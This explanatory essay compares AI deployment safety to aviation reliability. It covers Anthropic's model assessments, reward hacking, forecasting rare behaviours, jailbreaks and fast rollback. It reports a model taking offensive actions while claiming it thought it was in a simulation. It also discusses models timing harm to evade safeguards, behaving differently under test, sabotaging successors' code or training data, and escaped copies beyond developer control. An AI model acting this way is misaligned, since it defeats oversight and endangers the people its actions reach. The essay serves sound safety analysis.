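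Engineers calculate the chance that a twin-engine aircraft will lose both engines from the measured rate of single engine shutdowns. Anthropic's April assessment has the same structure. For a model to cause harm, it must attempt something harmful and the attempt must get past the company's monitoring and security, so Anthropic judged the two separately. If a model made a harmful attempt in one session per million and safeguards missed one attempt in a hundred, a harmful attempt would get past them in one session per 100 million.

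That assumes attempts at harm and safeguard failures are independent, but a model that chose when to attempt harm would do so where the safeguards were weakest. If it attempted harm only when nothing would stop it, the rate would be one in a million, a hundred times higher. Engines can also fail together from a shared cause, but not because one failure was timed to coincide with the other.

### Common harms with limited damage

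The same volume of use makes the deployment record excellent evidence about harms that are common, visible and limited. If a model gave seriously wrong advice about a medicine in one conversation per 100,000, a billion conversations a day would include 10,000 such errors. If reviewers could recognise these errors reliably, a single day's record would be enough to measure the rate to within about 2%.

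A developer could also try a new version on 1% of the conversations, or 10 million, in which the old version would have made about 100 errors. If the new version made 150, the increase would be very unlikely to be due to chance, and the developer could restore the old version the next morning. Waymo needed weeks of driving for a comparable check on injury crashes. Real users also ask about things that no tester thought of, so a day of limited release may reveal errors that months of testing missed.

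Small failures can also be evidence about larger ones. Anthropic tracks reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what the task was meant to require. It found that Opus 4.6 did this about as often as earlier models, apart from a moderate increase in over-eager behaviour when operating a computer through its graphical interface. These failures happen often enough to show a trend from one model to the next. But as with all precursors, a rare and serious failure may have causes that the small failures don't share.

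### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

A developer would prefer to know about rare failures before a billion people start using a model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Erik Jones and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to extrapolate from a test to a much larger number of queries.

A model can answer the same query differently each time, so every query has some chance of producing a particular bad answer. Jones and colleagues called this chance the elicitation probability. For a specific piece of text, researchers can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word, even if the model never produces that text during testing. They then look at the highest probabilities in the sample of queries. A larger sample will usually contain a riskier query, and extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century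 flood, describes how the highest probability should grow with sample size.

In the simplest version, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the logarithm of the highest probability by the same proportion. This invented example shows the effect:

| Number of queries | Chance of a bad answer to the riskiest query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
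| 100,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The power of ten falls by a third, from 6 to 4, and then by another third at each step. The model would probably never have given the bad answer in the test of 10,000 queries. The rule of three would then put the failure rate below one in 3,300, but it would not show that some query in the next million would produce a failure fairly easily.

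Jones and colleagues found that they could forecast when several kinds of bad behaviour would emerge, including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power, for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. This is a considerable improvement on counting failures. But a forecast from a test of 10,000 queries would cover at most 10 million, which is about 15 minutes of use at a billion conversations a day.

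The method also assumes that the test queries are a fair sample of real ones. It would miss a failure with an isolated trigger, such as a particular date, if no test query came close to that trigger. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the measured probabilities apply only to its behaviour in tests.

### A new model every few months

Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, but an AI model can have a successor within months. Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Mythos Preview in April and Mythos 5 in June, and its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September. METR's review of the August assessment appeared seven weeks later, when the public was already using a successor to one of the models it covered. Each model's record is therefore short, and most of the evidence about a new model must come from its predecessors. By Littlewood and Strigini's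 rule, if all eight of a model's predecessors had behaved well, that would support only a 90% chance that the new model behaves well, even if it closely resembles them.

The work that models do also changes. In February, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as highly capable at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. In April, it described such tasks for Mythos Preview as taking "hours or days" and said it was using that model more autonomously than any earlier one. A model that works alone for a day has more opportunities to do damage than one that answers a question and waits. The deployment record of earlier models contains little use of that kind, however many conversations it includes.

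Unlike the weather that aircraft fly through, some users also deliberately try to cause failures. They search for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and share the ones that work. Suppose a model has gone a billion conversations without giving a certain dangerous answer. If someone then publishes a working jailbreak and 10,000 people use it the next day, the rate on that day is more than 3,000 times the upper bound, although the model has not changed, because the clean record reflected what attackers knew at the time.

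A model may also behave differently when more is at stake. People usually learn how models act in dangerous situations by simulating those situations, but a model might act differently if it believed the danger was real. In the incident with the malicious software package, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic judged that there was clear evidence it was not, and that the model's actions were consistent with its knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, the model still took offensive actions while acknowledging that real harm was more likely.

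This single incident gives little evidence of how often Mythos 5 would behave that way, but it shows that a model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to how it will act. In its August assessment, Anthropic listed several related doubts, including that models might recognise tests more often than it believed and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grew larger. Any of these possibilities would make the assumption of stationarity false without showing up in the earlier record.

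### Correcting every copy at once

Every copy of a model normally runs on the same weights, so a flaw in them is a common-mode fault. It is present in every conversation from the first day, and anyone who finds a reliable way to trigger it can do so in many conversations at once. But a developer that runs the model on its own computers can replace or withdraw every copy in hours. Airlines needed days to change the software on the A320 and years to modify fuel tanks. A developer that has published the weights cannot replace or withdraw the copies other people hold.

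A fast correction to a model is not always a good one. A fault in a model is harder to locate than a bolt missing from a door plug, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that no engineer wrote. Retraining can suppress a bad behaviour in the cases a developer tests but leave it in others, or change other behaviour. It also produces a slightly different model, to which the earlier record only partly applies.

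In its April assessment, Anthropic reported that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview. It did not think they posed a significant danger with that model, but said the same standard of care would be insufficient for more capable ones. Continued airworthiness is meant to catch this kind of error early. It is still unclear whether the corrections will keep pace with the models, since Anthropic said it needed to speed up its work on reducing risk.

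Some of the failures that concern Anthropic would damage the process of correction itself, such as a model hiding weaknesses in computer code to help later models, or corrupting the data used to train them. A cracked bearing, by contrast, cannot alter the inspection schedule for the next aircraft. Developers also use models to check other models. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had Opus 4.5 score each training environment from 0 to 100 for how strongly it might reward the pursuit of power or broad influence over the world, and no score was above 18. For Mythos Preview, people also reviewed the highest-scoring environments and found nothing worrying. Human review matters because a model trained by similar methods may share the blind spots of the model it helps assess.

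An industry can learn from an accident only if the loss is limited and the industry survives to apply the lesson. Wrong medical advice and faulty code usually meet those conditions. A copy of a dangerous model running on computers its developer does not control might not, because the developer could improve every model it still had without being able to change or switch off the escaped copy.
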